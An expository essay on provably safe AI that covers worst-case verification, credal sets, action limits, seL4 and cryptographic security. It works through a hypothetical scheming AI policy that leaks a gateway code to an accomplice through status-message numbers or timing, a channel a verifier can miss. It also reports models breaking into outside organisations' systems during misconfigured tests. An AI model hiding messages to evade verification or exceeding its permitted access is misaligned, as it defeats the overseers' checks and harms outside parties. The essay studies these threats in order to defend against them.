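If only the opponent has a limited view, the verifier can simplify the problem by assuming that the opponent sees everything. This is sound because a better-informed opponent can do anything that a worse-informed one can. But in the gateway example, this assumption would give the opponent the secret code, so only "closed" would pass.

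The solution is to leave the code out of the state until somebody guesses. In the model, the first guess then succeeds with probability 1/1,000, the second with probability 1/999 if the first failed, and so on. The opponent sees the whole state but still doesn't know the code, because the state doesn't contain one yet. This works only if nothing the opponent sees depends on the code.

### Games that people have solved

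The same kind of calculation has already produced guarantees for games far too large for any person to analyse.

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that neither player can force a win in American checkers, so a program that follows their proof never loses, whatever moves its opponent makes. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Starting in 1989, their computers worked backwards through all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces on the board, then searched forwards from the opening until the two calculations met. About 10¹⁴ calculations were enough, because a proof that one side can draw must cover every move by the opponent but needs only one good move for that side in each position.

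Poker adds hidden cards. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, studied the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, which has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Their program played against itself, shifting towards the actions that would have worked better. The computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

The researchers then measured the strategy's **exploitability**, which is how much more the best possible opponent would win on average against it than against perfect play. They computed that opponent's play exactly by going through the whole game with the strategy fixed. The opponent would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not be confident from the results alone that the strategy was imperfect.

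That bound would have held even if the self-play had gone wrong, because the bound came from a separate calculation of the best reply. Nobody can calculate the best reply to KataGo this way, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions. KataGo's developers had only its results against the opponents it had played.

Solved games are therefore good evidence that worst-case guarantees can be useful, since both strategies achieve worthwhile results even against opponents that know them completely. But both games have short, complete rules, and a draw or a tiny loss is acceptable. In a model of the world, the worst case is often a catastrophe, and nobody has a complete list of the rules.

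### Credal sets and infra-Bayesianism

A sound world model also has to handle quantities that nobody knows exactly. If the adversary could choose all of them, the model would have to allow for all the air molecules in a room gathering in one corner, since nothing strictly prevents it. Assigning a probability to every unknown would treat the other system as a random process, like the weather, rather than as an adversary.

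Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed a middle course based on credal sets. His late-2022 draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, describes these convex sets of distributions as the standard way to combine chance with choices that have no probabilities. He notes that mathematicians have rediscovered the idea many times under different names. In a comment, he recalled that he used to criticise the computer scientist Stuart Russell's plans for provably safe AI on the grounds that no formal model can prove anything about the real world. He had come to think that good enough models were possible, but quite likely only with credal sets.

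The worst case over a credal set is easy to calculate because expected harm is a weighted average, so if the set has corners, the maximum lies at one of them. Suppose the gateway with 20 guesses a day is attacked on between 0.1% and 3% of days. The verifier only has to check 3%. On "open" the probability of harm is 0.03 × 0.9 = 2.7%, which fails the 1% tolerance. On "checked" it is 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06%, which passes with a value of 7. The credal set gives an intermediate answer, since the full worst case allowed only "closed" and the fitted model allowed "open".

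The 3% is hard to justify. It would be reasonable for disk failures, which don't respond to the choice of setting, but an opponent can decide to attack every day. Unless something stops it, the credal set has to run from 0% to 100%, and its worst case is the policy "attack today". Credal sets keep a proof from being too pessimistic about chance, but they don't reduce the harm a free agent can choose to do.

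**Infra-Bayesianism**, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, extends this way of thinking to agents that learn. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent can bet that a randomly drawn ball will be black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever the proportion, or that it will be red or yellow, which could have a probability as low as 1/3. A cautious agent bets on black or yellow.

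Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it simply updates each distribution in its set, the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3 and that of red between 1/3 and 1. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent wants to switch. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this reversal by keeping, for each distribution, the original probabilities and the winnings the bet would have earned on yellow. Black then still scores 2/3 in every case, while red could score as little as 1/3.

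This matters for a system that revises its plans as it runs, because the proof covers the original plan and would not apply to one revised in the way described.

To compute with these sets in a continuous world, a verifier can divide the world into cells and replace each probability of moving between cells with an interval wide enough to cover every point in the cell. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, davidad argues that such methods can give sound bounds, though perhaps not tight ones, in finite time even for a model with uncountably many states. He doesn't expect present methods to scale well and wants powerful AI to help find the proofs. If the AI only suggests which part of the problem to split next, a bad suggestion wastes time, but the bound that the checker calculates remains valid.

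*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, reports that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. For agents trained by trial and error, model checking still worked only in simple environments.

### Would some model expose every scheme?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, made the boldest claim for this middle course in a comment under davidad's post. He was summarising the plan as he understood it, and made clear that he wasn't defending it.

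In his summary, people build a detailed model of the world, from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects, and interpret it as a convex set of models that hopefully contains something close to reality. They then look for a policy that provably has a high probability, in every model, of doing one modest task, such as putting two nearly identical strawberries on a plate, with no other large effect. The key hope is that for any unfriendly AI, some model in the convex hull would reveal its hidden scheme, so its policy would fail, and that enough probability would remain in the models for reasonable policies to pass.

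In this claim, the unfriendly AI proposes π. But its scheme may need an outside partner, so the claim also depends on Σ. We can test the claim with a small extension of the gateway example.

Suppose the gateway is on "checked", with five guesses a day, and the verified system also publishes a daily status message with a three-digit reference number. The number is unrelated to the code under an honest policy, but under a scheming policy it is the code plus 123, with any thousands digit dropped. A person reading the messages couldn't tell the two policies apart.

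For each reference number, the verifier works out which codes could have gone with it and lets the opponent try the five most likely. The opponent succeeds 0.5% of the time under the honest policy, where all 1,000 codes remain equally likely, and every time under the scheming policy, where only one code remains. The verifier doesn't have to work out the cipher, because Σ contains every way of turning a reference number into guesses, including the one that subtracts 123. Even a policy whose reference numbers gave away only the code's last digit would fail verification, because the opponent would succeed 5% of the time.

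Both parts of the claim hold here. The scheme fails because the outside partner can do anything with what it sees. The honest policy passes because the code is still random. If the model had also assumed a worst-case code, every policy would have failed.

Taking the convex hull, however, does not help expose the scheme. In a mixture of two models, the probability of harm is a weighted average of the probabilities in each, so it can't exceed the higher one. If the scheme looks harmless in every listed model, it looks harmless in every mixture of them. The check catches more if the worst case can use a different model at each step, such as a plan that needs one model to hold on Monday and another on Tuesday. But each step must still be possible in at least one of the models.

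If the scheming policy hid the code in the time of day at which it sent the message, and the model didn't include the time of day, the verifier would report 0.5%. The claim is therefore true of schemes that work through things the model represents, but false or at best unsupported for all others. Kolly and Segerie similarly concede that infra-Bayesianism helps with known unknowns but doesn't solve the problem of unknown unknowns. One commenter on their post, who had years of experience simulating quantum chemistry, thought the required level of detail was far from achievable. Simulating a cube one nanometre wide could take days on hundreds of processor cores.

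Soares saw that the plan relied heavily on convex sets, and he suggested a test. If the idea is right, there should be a toy example in which the only policies that pass do some new, milder kind of optimisation. He reported that davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on his list. Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. Their roadmap scheduled a toy version of the video game *Super Mario* for the third quarter of 2023, followed by a model of electricity grids.

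Nobody appears to have published the example that Soares asked for. The status-message example doesn't qualify, because an ordinary maximiser that keeps the code secret passes it as easily as a mild one. In March 2024 davidad marked his draft as largely outdated by his ARIA programme thesis, so a change of priorities may partly explain the lack of an example.

Soares also mentioned a harder problem, which comes from the AI that searches for a policy to satisfy the theorem. If some policies satisfy the theorem but do harm outside the model, a stronger search is more likely to find one.

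### Five premises

The case for treating another AI system as a worst-case adversary rests on five premises.

1. Its actions are unlimited: it can do anything that the model's states and physical laws allow.
2. Its computation is unlimited, so it finds the best policy if there is one.
3. Its aims are hostile or unknown.
4. Its program is unknown.
5. It can respond to π.

These premises imply that the modeller can't exclude any policies, so Σ must contain them all. Each premise is necessary, because dropping any one removes policies from Σ. To include the fifth premise, suppose that σ takes as input the verified system's program π and everything that happens afterwards.

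| Premise dropped | What remains in Σ | Example at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited actions | Policies that use only the permitted actions | Five guesses a day instead of 20 cut the risk from 2% to 0.5% |
| Unlimited computation | Policies that a computer of a given size can carry out | The company can send the code to customers in encrypted form, which an unlimited opponent would decode |
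| Hostile or unknown aims | Policies that serve the known aims | A system that gains nothing from the records and pays for every guess doesn't attack |
| Unknown program | The policy that the program carries out | The verifier can analyse that program directly |
| Response to π | Policies that do the same thing whatever π is | If the verified system secretly picks one of ten gateways with different flaws, an attack prepared for one flaw works one time in ten |

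The first two premises are false of every physical system, since no computer is infinite. The argument for assuming the worst case still holds if the modeller can't prove a limit tight enough to matter. A limit of 10⁵⁰ guesses a day, for example, would be true but too loose to help.

People dispute the third premise more, because an unknown system isn't necessarily hostile. A modeller who gives a system a 1% chance of being hostile calculates a risk of 0.9% on "open", which passes. But that 1% is hard to justify for a system that would behave well whether or not it was hostile, and the reasoning fails quickly as the number of systems grows. If the gateway serves 100 unrelated systems, each with a 1% chance of being hostile, there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

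*Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* reports that davidad, who originated the plan, has moved strongly away from his earlier belief that AI threatens human survival, because the models seem to be acquiring a grasp of what is good. Even if he is right about the leading systems, a gateway open to the public also has to deal with systems that somebody has altered to attack it.

The fifth premise also holds for some agents that aren't adversaries. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million-mile safety record may stop being valid if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. Those drivers are responding to π, even though they aren't hostile.

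### Two ways to fail

The worst-case method sometimes fails by producing a vacuous guarantee. davidad calls paralysis, in which the AI system does nothing, the most likely way for his programme to fail. He thinks some valuable tasks can avoid it, such as building robots that install solar panels without harming animals or damaging buildings and talk to people only from a tightly structured script.

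He also wants the model to leave people's future decisions open, so that the safest plan is the one that interferes with them least. The researcher Wei Dai asked how such a system could do anything useful, since almost any such action changes what people do afterwards. Another critic, Joe Collman, added that even policies that meet the specification may be unwelcome, because it doesn't include everything people care about.

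A vacuous guarantee is at least easy to notice, and the developer learns of it before deployment, so davidad expects a wrong hypothesis in his plan to lead to a flop rather than a catastrophe.

The other failure is that the real system does something the model doesn't include, such as bribing an employee for the code. The verifier then reports a low risk without warning that anything is missing. The poker strategy has the same weakness, because its guarantee assumes a random shuffle. In 1999, security researchers showed that they could predict the cards on a real poker site by reconstructing the random numbers its shuffling program used.

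Fixing one failure tends to cause the other. A model that includes bribery is more accurate, but "checked" now fails unless the company can bound the chance that a bribe succeeds. Undiscovered software flaws cause the same problem on a larger scale. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post asked whether the world model would have to know about all of them. It wouldn't, but it would have to allow for a flaw wherever nobody has proved there is none, so the opponent may be able to take over every unverified computer in the model.

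A developer who gets a vacuous result also has an incentive to fix it the wrong way, because the quickest way to get a useful system past the verifier is to delete opponent actions from the model until something passes. If the real opponent can still take a deleted action, the verifier will no longer detect the failures that action could cause.

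## Limits on what the other system can do

A model can legitimately leave out an opponent's action if somebody has also made that action impossible in reality. The company did this when it rebuilt the gateway to accept only five guesses a day. Such an **action limit** restricts what the other system can physically or technically do, however intelligent it is. A verifier can use the limit without knowing anything about the system's aims.

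### Sixty metres

Suppose a verified robot works in a freight yard where another company's AI system drives a truck. The yard has concrete shelters that the truck can't enter, and the robot can always reach one within 3 seconds. The specification is that the truck never hits the robot. Nobody outside the other company knows how its AI works, so Σ has to contain every way of driving. If the model let the truck be anywhere at any moment, only a robot that never left its shelter would pass verification.

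The truck moves at no more than 20 m/s, so for the first 3 seconds it stays within 60 m of its starting point, however it steers. If it starts at least 60 m from every point on the robot's route to the shelter, the robot gets there first. In the model, the probability of a collision is then 0, however intelligent the driver is.

This is a simple case of **reachability analysis**. The reachable set R(t) contains every position the truck could occupy after t seconds, and the proof shows that the robot stays outside R(t) until it is in the shelter. The exact set depends on the truck's steering, its engine and the walls of the yard. A disc of radius 20t always contains it, so the model is still sound if the verifier uses the disc instead.

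A more precise method works backwards from the collisions to find every state from which the truck could force a crash. The two-server game used the same method. In a continuous world, though, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model, such as positions, speeds and headings, so the disc is often the more practical choice.

How much separation the robot needs depends on what the modeller can establish:

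| What the modeller can establish | Separation needed |
|---|---|
| The truck moves at most 20 m/s | 60 m |
| The same, but the robot takes 0.5 s to react and its sensors may misplace the truck by 2 m | 72 m |
| The truck moves at most 25 m/s | 75 m |
| The truck is standing still and accelerates at no more than 4 m/s² | 18 m |
| Nothing moves faster than light | 900,000 km |

Only the last row depends on a law of nature alone, and the distance it requires is more than twice the distance to the Moon. The useful rows depend on facts about this truck, including whether the AI driving it can reprogram its speed limiter.

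The robot also has to work all day, and in eight hours the truck can go anywhere in the yard. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that avoids this problem, called the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller does the work, a simpler backup can take over and bring the system to safety, and the verifier only has to show that the backup could still succeed after the next step or two. Here the robot may carry on for another second if the truck is at least 80 m from the route to shelter that the robot will have a second from now. The truck can close 20 m of that gap in that second, which leaves 60 m. If the next check fails, the robot goes to its shelter. Each step has a risk of 0, so risk does not build up over time as the small daily risks at the gateway did over a month.

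The truck can still park 50 m away and keep the robot in its shelter until evening without breaking the guarantee, so the robot can't do its work. Ammann describes the full task as a reach-avoid problem, in which a system must reach a goal while staying out of forbidden states. An action limit can be enough for the "avoid" part and still let the opponent block the "reach" part. To prevent this, the yard's owner would need another measure, such as a rule that trucks leave after ten minutes and a gate that enforces it.

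### Energy, permissions and budgets

If the robot has nowhere to retreat to, the owner could put a barrier around it. A 10-tonne truck at 20 m/s has 2 million joules of kinetic energy (½mv²), so a barrier that absorbs 3 million joules will stop it. Two trucks that hit the barrier together have 4 million and will break through. Energy limits therefore have to cover the combined energy of all the opponents that could hit at once. Speed limits don't depend on the number of opponents, because ten trucks 60 m away can't reach the robot any sooner than one can.

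Distance also limits how quickly a remote computer can respond. Light takes 10 milliseconds to travel 3,000 km, so a system that far away can't learn of an event and respond to it in under 20 milliseconds. If the verified system reveals a one-time password and finishes using it within 15 milliseconds, the distant system can't interfere. But the limit depends on the distance to the nearest accomplice, which might be a copy of the same system in the next building.

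Access limits depend on which interfaces and permissions exist. If an outside system can reach the company's records only through the gateway, and the gateway has no command for deleting a record, then "delete" is not among its actions. An access limit can also restrict how much information gets through. Ammann suggests requiring a powerful but untrusted AI to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, the designer can cap the number of bits instead.

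In the gateway example, suppose a contractor's AI knows today's three-digit code and wants to pass it to an accomplice outside, who has five guesses. With m bits, the AI can send 2ᵐ different messages, each pointing to a different set of five codes. The accomplice then succeeds with probability at most 2ᵐ × 0.5%. One bit raises this limit from 0.5% to 1%, which is exactly the tolerance, and two bits raise it to 2%.

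The timing of replies can also leak the code, as in the status-message example, and a commenter on Ammann's post raised this problem for these one-bit answers. If the accomplice can tell eight arrival times apart, every reply carries four bits instead of one, and the risk becomes 8%. The company can close this channel by releasing all replies at a fixed hour. The commenter also mentioned that the energy the AI uses for different questions could leak information, which would need a separate remedy. Engineers call unintended routes like these **side channels**.

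Budgets limit attempts, money or time. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most p, whatever happened before it, then the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is at most np. A counter in the company's own software enforces n at the gateway. A limit based on money is harder to enforce. If each attempt costs £50 and the attacker has £10,000, the attacker can make at most 200 attempts. The company can enforce the price, but not how much money the attacker has, and a capable AI system might earn, borrow or steal more. Time limits work well when the verified side controls the clock, as when a password expires at midnight.

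### Laws that bind every agent

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, make the most ambitious case for action limits in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. In a talk later that year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that by "provable" he meant harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics", rather than proof that would persuade a judge.

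One proposal is to use secure hardware that checks whether a formal rule is met before a dangerous device acts. A drone wouldn't take off, and a data-centre chip wouldn't run a program, without a valid proof that doing so met the rule. An untrusted AI could write the program and find the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The proposal cites a checker for one mathematical system that is 300 lines long.

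In an online exchange, Omohundro later described the aim more exactly as a formal guarantee against every attack path open to a specified class of adversaries. This is the "for every σ in Σ" of the guarantee, and its strength depends mostly on how that class is specified. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he says that proofs about the software are enough if the adversary can attack only through the digital channels that the designers built. If it can attack the device physically, the proof needs a model of the device and a stronger class of adversary than engineers normally consider.

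Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. They suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys, so that the attacker can't use the machine. They would like proofs that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but list this as an unsolved problem. They also note that an opponent could disable such a machine just by triggering its sensors.

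"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid existential risk from AI. It relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way.

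The theorem is right, but it concerns a violation in some model of the axioms, and a sound model deliberately allows more than can happen in the world. For example, the disc of radius 20t includes positions on the far side of a thick wall, so a robot standing 30 m from the truck behind that wall has no proof of safety in the disc model, although the truck can't touch it. A missing proof may mean that the system has a hole, or only that somebody should add the wall to the model. Their practical advice still holds, since nobody can tell which it is without looking.

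### Actions missing from the list

Physics limits what the other system can do, but the verifier works only from a list of actions that somebody wrote down. Let q be the probability that the list omits something the other system can do. If the list is complete, the proof applies and the risk is at most ε. If it isn't, we cautiously assume the worst happens, so the overall risk is at most ε + q. For "checked" with five guesses, that is 0.5% + q, which meets the gateway's 1% tolerance only if q, which the proof doesn't establish, is at most 0.5%.

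RowHammer is a well-known example of an effect that formal models omit. In almost any formal model of a computer, reading one part of memory changes nothing elsewhere. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported that on 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, reading one row of cells very many times could flip bits in neighbouring rows. The following year, Google's security researchers showed that an ordinary program could use this to take control of a computer. A proof that the operating system's code was correct would have remained valid, because the fault was in the memory hardware.

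Once engineers know of an effect, they can add it to the model. For RowHammer, they can set a budget for how many times a program may read a row of memory before the hardware refreshes it. They have to update this budget as chips change. In 2014 tests, it took at least 139,000 accesses to cause an error, but by 2020 fewer than 10,000 were enough on some newer chips with smaller, more tightly packed cells.

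Ammann's defence of the framework limits it to AI systems that may be able to give rogue actors much greater power to cause harm, but are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone (*in silico*). No one could claim to have listed what a system with that capability can do, because some of its options would depend on physics that people don't know.

The ceiling is necessary, but it seems too high to protect the list. RowHammer needed no new physics. Engineers already understood that neighbouring memory cells disturb each other, but they had not thought of using the disturbance to attack computers. Software flaws are even easier to find. Ammann's 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals cites a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems. The 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine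 running OpenBSD by connecting to it. A system far below the ceiling can therefore find actions that experts missed for decades. Using the ceiling also requires measuring a system's capability to establish that it is below the ceiling.

In the discussion of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued that the world's five million bridges rarely fail because engineers follow well-tested design rules. He proposed writing such rules in a formal language, so that a computer could check that an AI's design follows them. One reply was that the rules are not robust to adversarial optimisation. They usually produce a sound bridge when the designer wants one, but a designer who wanted the bridge to collapse could obey every rule while looking for places where the rules fall short of good engineering.

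The critic is right about the current rules. Their record of success comes from honest designers, just as KataGo's came from opponents trying to play good Go. Omohundro largely agreed that present practice wouldn't survive powerful adversaries, and said this was why proofs should cover the whole space of an adversary's actions. But that space is difficult to specify. The bridge's designer may choose materials, joints, the order of assembly and much else, and the adversary can exploit any weakness that the list of choices omits.

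The exchange also covered the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which killed six people. A container ship had lost power and hit a pier. A sceptic asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The proof is impossibly hard at the level of basic physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. No level of detail in between is obviously the right one.

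Engineers can sometimes avoid this choice by placing an action limit close to where the harm would occur. Omohundro asked whether the designers could have strengthened the bridge's piers to absorb an impact. A barrier that stops the heaviest ship in the channel at its highest speed protects the bridge whether the cause is a blackout, a drunk captain or a hostile AI at the helm. The proof then needs a limit on the ship's mass and speed and a model of the barrier, but no model of the ship's generators.

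Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects more generally in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but shares Dickson's doubts about world models, and would rather people did threat modelling directly, asking what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen. He evidently also wrote a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that calls the claim that sound bounds can be non-vacuous "risible" and asks for a demonstration project.

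The 60 m separation seems to be a small counterexample to the objection. It is sound if the assumed top speed of the truck is right, and it lets a robot work. The objection is much stronger where nobody can name the quantity to limit, as when the other system's action is a conversation with a person. Ammann concedes part of this and doesn't think the approach suits chatbots. For action limits, a world model and a threat model are nearly the same document, because both state what the opponent can do. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this document can ever be complete enough to justify the word "guarantee".

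He also ridicules the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which he says would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that he never meant this. In his proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. The proof would then cover what the machine makes, but not how its products affect humans or whether the board chose well.

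Even a complete list is useless if it describes a different machine. Dickson asks how anyone could know that a machine is the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. He thinks this would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to allow. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, though she accepts that this still requires trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

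In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The evaluators had misconfigured the tests, so the agents' actual surroundings differed from the description. The description did not include affecting an outside organisation among the agents' options, so a proof that used it would have been correct and would have missed the harm. The cause was ordinary human error in setting up a computer network, not new physics or a hardware effect, which suggests that q is often much larger than 0.5%.

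### Enforcing a limit with verified software

An access limit holds only if the software that enforces it has no exploitable flaw. The best evidence that people can build such software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices). A program running on seL4 can act on something only if it holds a permission token for it, and the kernel keeps the tokens where programs can't forge them. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification says, and that a program can't change memory it has no permission to change.

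A verifier can use the proof of the seL4 kernel to establish limits on what another system can do. Suppose another company's AI runs inside a compartment on seL4. Σ then contains every program the AI could write, and none of them can alter memory outside the compartment, because the proof covers every sequence of requests to the kernel.

The proof assumes that the hardware works as specified, so it doesn't cover RowHammer. The kernel's basic proof also doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing.

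HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, put the seL4 kernel and other verified components into real vehicles and hired people to attack them. According to Ammann's programme thesis, the components withstood sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter. In one exercise the attackers began with full control of one compartment of the helicopter's mission computer and couldn't break out of it. The test shows that a verified boundary can contain an intruder who is already inside, which is the situation a verifier has to assume with an untrusted AI. However, the attackers were human professionals with limited time, so the test is weaker evidence about q than the proof is about ε.

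The effort required has kept this method rare. The Ammann call puts the effort for seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. It argues that AI is changing this, and cites a benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write code and prove it correct for 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, but only 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27% in the proof language Lean.

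The call defines "pure cyber" attacks as those that work by sending bits through wires. It rests on the argument that the possible attacks of this kind are bounded and, in principle, fully describable. If a proof confines a program to its specified behaviour, an attacker has no unspecified behaviour to exploit. One project the call suggests is a verified controller for a private network, which would let only authorised devices discover or reach each other. The proof would assume that the encrypted tunnels between devices are secure and that whoever issues identities does so correctly, so it would not cover an attacker who obtained a genuine identity by fraud.

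A footnote openly excludes misconfiguration, compromised suppliers, manipulation of staff and physical side channels. By the call's estimate, pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the damage from cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave well over half of today's losses untouched. Attackers would also have a strong incentive to switch to the excluded routes. The 2026 test failures fall under these exclusions because misconfiguration caused them.

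The organisers don't rely on the proofs alone, and they warn that a threat model may omit real attack paths. They plan to work in eight-week cycles. Each team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one week, and everyone reviews the results in the final week. The red team can watch the whole process, so it starts with more knowledge of the design than most attackers.

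The projects have not yet reported any results. The call scheduled the first cycle to begin on 1 September 2026, which puts the first week of attacks in mid-October. Ammann's programme is still taking applications from more teams, and the next deadline is 31 October.

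## Limits on what the other system can compute

A proof about the private network in Ammann's call has to assume that the encrypted tunnels between devices are secure. No action limit can justify that assumption, because an opponent that records the traffic could in principle try every key on its own machines. The messages stay secret only if this takes more calculation than the opponent can do, so the proof depends on a **computational limit**, a bound on how much calculation the other system can perform.

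Cryptographers have worked with such limits for about half a century, and no other field has a more developed practice of proving safety against opponents restricted only in this way. They publish a design, assume that the attacker has studied it, and prove statements about every attacker within a given computational limit, whatever its aims or methods.

### Any attacker of a given size

*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) analysed encryption in terms of **concrete security**. Concrete security statements have the form "any attacker that uses at most t steps of computation and q queries succeeds with probability at most ε". A query is a request to the system under attack, for example to encrypt a message the attacker chose. In the notation of the guarantee, Σ contains every policy that stays within t and q.

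In one of their four definitions of success, the attacker submits pairs of messages. The system tosses a coin once at the start to decide whether to encrypt the left or the right message of every pair, and the attacker has to say which it encrypted. The attacker's **advantage** is its probability of answering "left" when the system encrypts the left messages, minus its probability of answering "left" when the system encrypts the right ones. The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for reliable decoding.

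This definition is enough to protect the gateway. Suppose the company emails its customers the encrypted three-digit code, and an attacker with five guesses records the email. An attacker that learns nothing from the email gets in 0.5% of the time. If the attacker did noticeably better, anyone could use it to win the game with pairs by submitting the real code and a string of zeros, passing the encrypted result to the attacker, and checking whether it got in. So the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.5% + ε.

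The older theory of encryption was asymptotic. Under its definitions, no efficient attacker would succeed once the keys were long enough, but the definitions didn't specify how long. Bellare and colleagues showed that definitions equivalent in that theory can differ a lot in practice. In a weaker version of the game, the attacker submits only one pair. Security in the one-pair game implies security in the full game, but the bound on the advantage grows in proportion to the number of pairs. If the one-pair advantage is at most 2⁻⁶⁰ and the attacker can submit 2³⁰ pairs, the bound for the full game is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion.

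The query limit matters even for an attacker with a slow computer. CBC, for years the most popular way of encrypting long messages, splits a message into blocks and mixes each block with the encrypted block before it. If two encrypted blocks are equal, the attacker learns how two blocks of the message differ. After n blocks of b bits each, the chance of a match is about n²/2ᵇ⁺¹. With 8-byte blocks it reaches one in a million after about 47 megabytes of traffic, and with 16-byte blocks after about 400 petabytes. Bellare and colleagues proved that bounds of this kind are tight, meaning that real attacks match them. The company can enforce the query limit q by changing the key often enough, but it can't control t, because the attacker owns the computers.

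### Keys and growing computers

The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every key. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work.

| Key length | Time to try every key at 10¹⁸ trials a second | The same after ten years of fivefold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 18 seconds | 2 microseconds |
| 80 bits | 14 days | 0.1 seconds |
| 128 bits | 10¹³ years | 1 million years |
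| 256 bits | 4 × 10⁵¹ years | 4 × 10⁴⁴ years |

An attacker that makes 10¹⁸ trials a second for a year has a chance of about one in 10¹³ of finding a 128-bit key. If its computing power grows fivefold each year, it can search keys about log₂ 5, or 2.3, bits longer each year with the same chance of success. The defender can offset a decade of this growth by adding 24 bits to the key, which takes almost no extra computation.

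However, the defender has to do this in advance, because an attacker can record a message today and decode it when its computers are good enough. If the message had to stay secret for 30 years and growth continued throughout, the margin would shrink by 70 bits, and a 128-bit key would end up as weak as a 58-bit key is now.

Growth can't continue for ever, and physics limits t regardless of the attacker's budget. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each trial erases at least one bit, trying every 128-bit key takes at least about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year, so physics alone doesn't protect a 128-bit key. Trying every 256-bit key would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 10²² years. These figures assume ordinary computers. A quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm would need only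 about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit key, though it would have to do most of them one after another.

### Attackers that never guess

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983) models the attacker differently. The attacker controls the whole network, so it can read, block, replay and alter messages, and build new ones from any parts it has. It can open an encrypted message only if it has the key, and it never guesses a key. The model therefore has no t, q or ε. It is an action limit on symbols, since the attacker may combine them as cleverly as it likes, but only by the listed rules.

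Software can check protocols against this attacker with little human help, and it finds mistakes that people miss. In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that an attacker could impersonate a user in a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had published 17 years earlier. The attacker did this by passing messages between two conversations at the right moments, without breaking any encryption.

The same model would give a wrong answer for the gateway. In a Dolev-Yao proof, the three-digit code is a secret that the attacker doesn't have and can't guess, so "checked" has no risk even with 20 guesses a day, when the real risk is 2%. For some kinds of encryption, cryptographers have proved that a symbolic proof implies a computational one, but only under restrictions on how the protocol uses the encryption.

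### Counting the attacker's steps in a proof

Proofs in the computational model nearly always take the form of a **reduction**, an argument that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard. In a 2022 talk on their work, Barbosa and colleagues wrote it like this. For every attacker A on the scheme, there is an algorithm B for the hard problem such that

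adv_scheme(A) ≤ adv_problem(B) + ε and cost(B) ≤ cost(A) + δ

with ε and δ small. Usually B runs A as a subroutine, answers its queries, and turns its success into a solution.

The inequality that limits B's computation is essential because an algorithm with unlimited time can often solve the hard problem with certainty. Without that limit, the other inequality would only prove that A's advantage is at most 1, which is always true.

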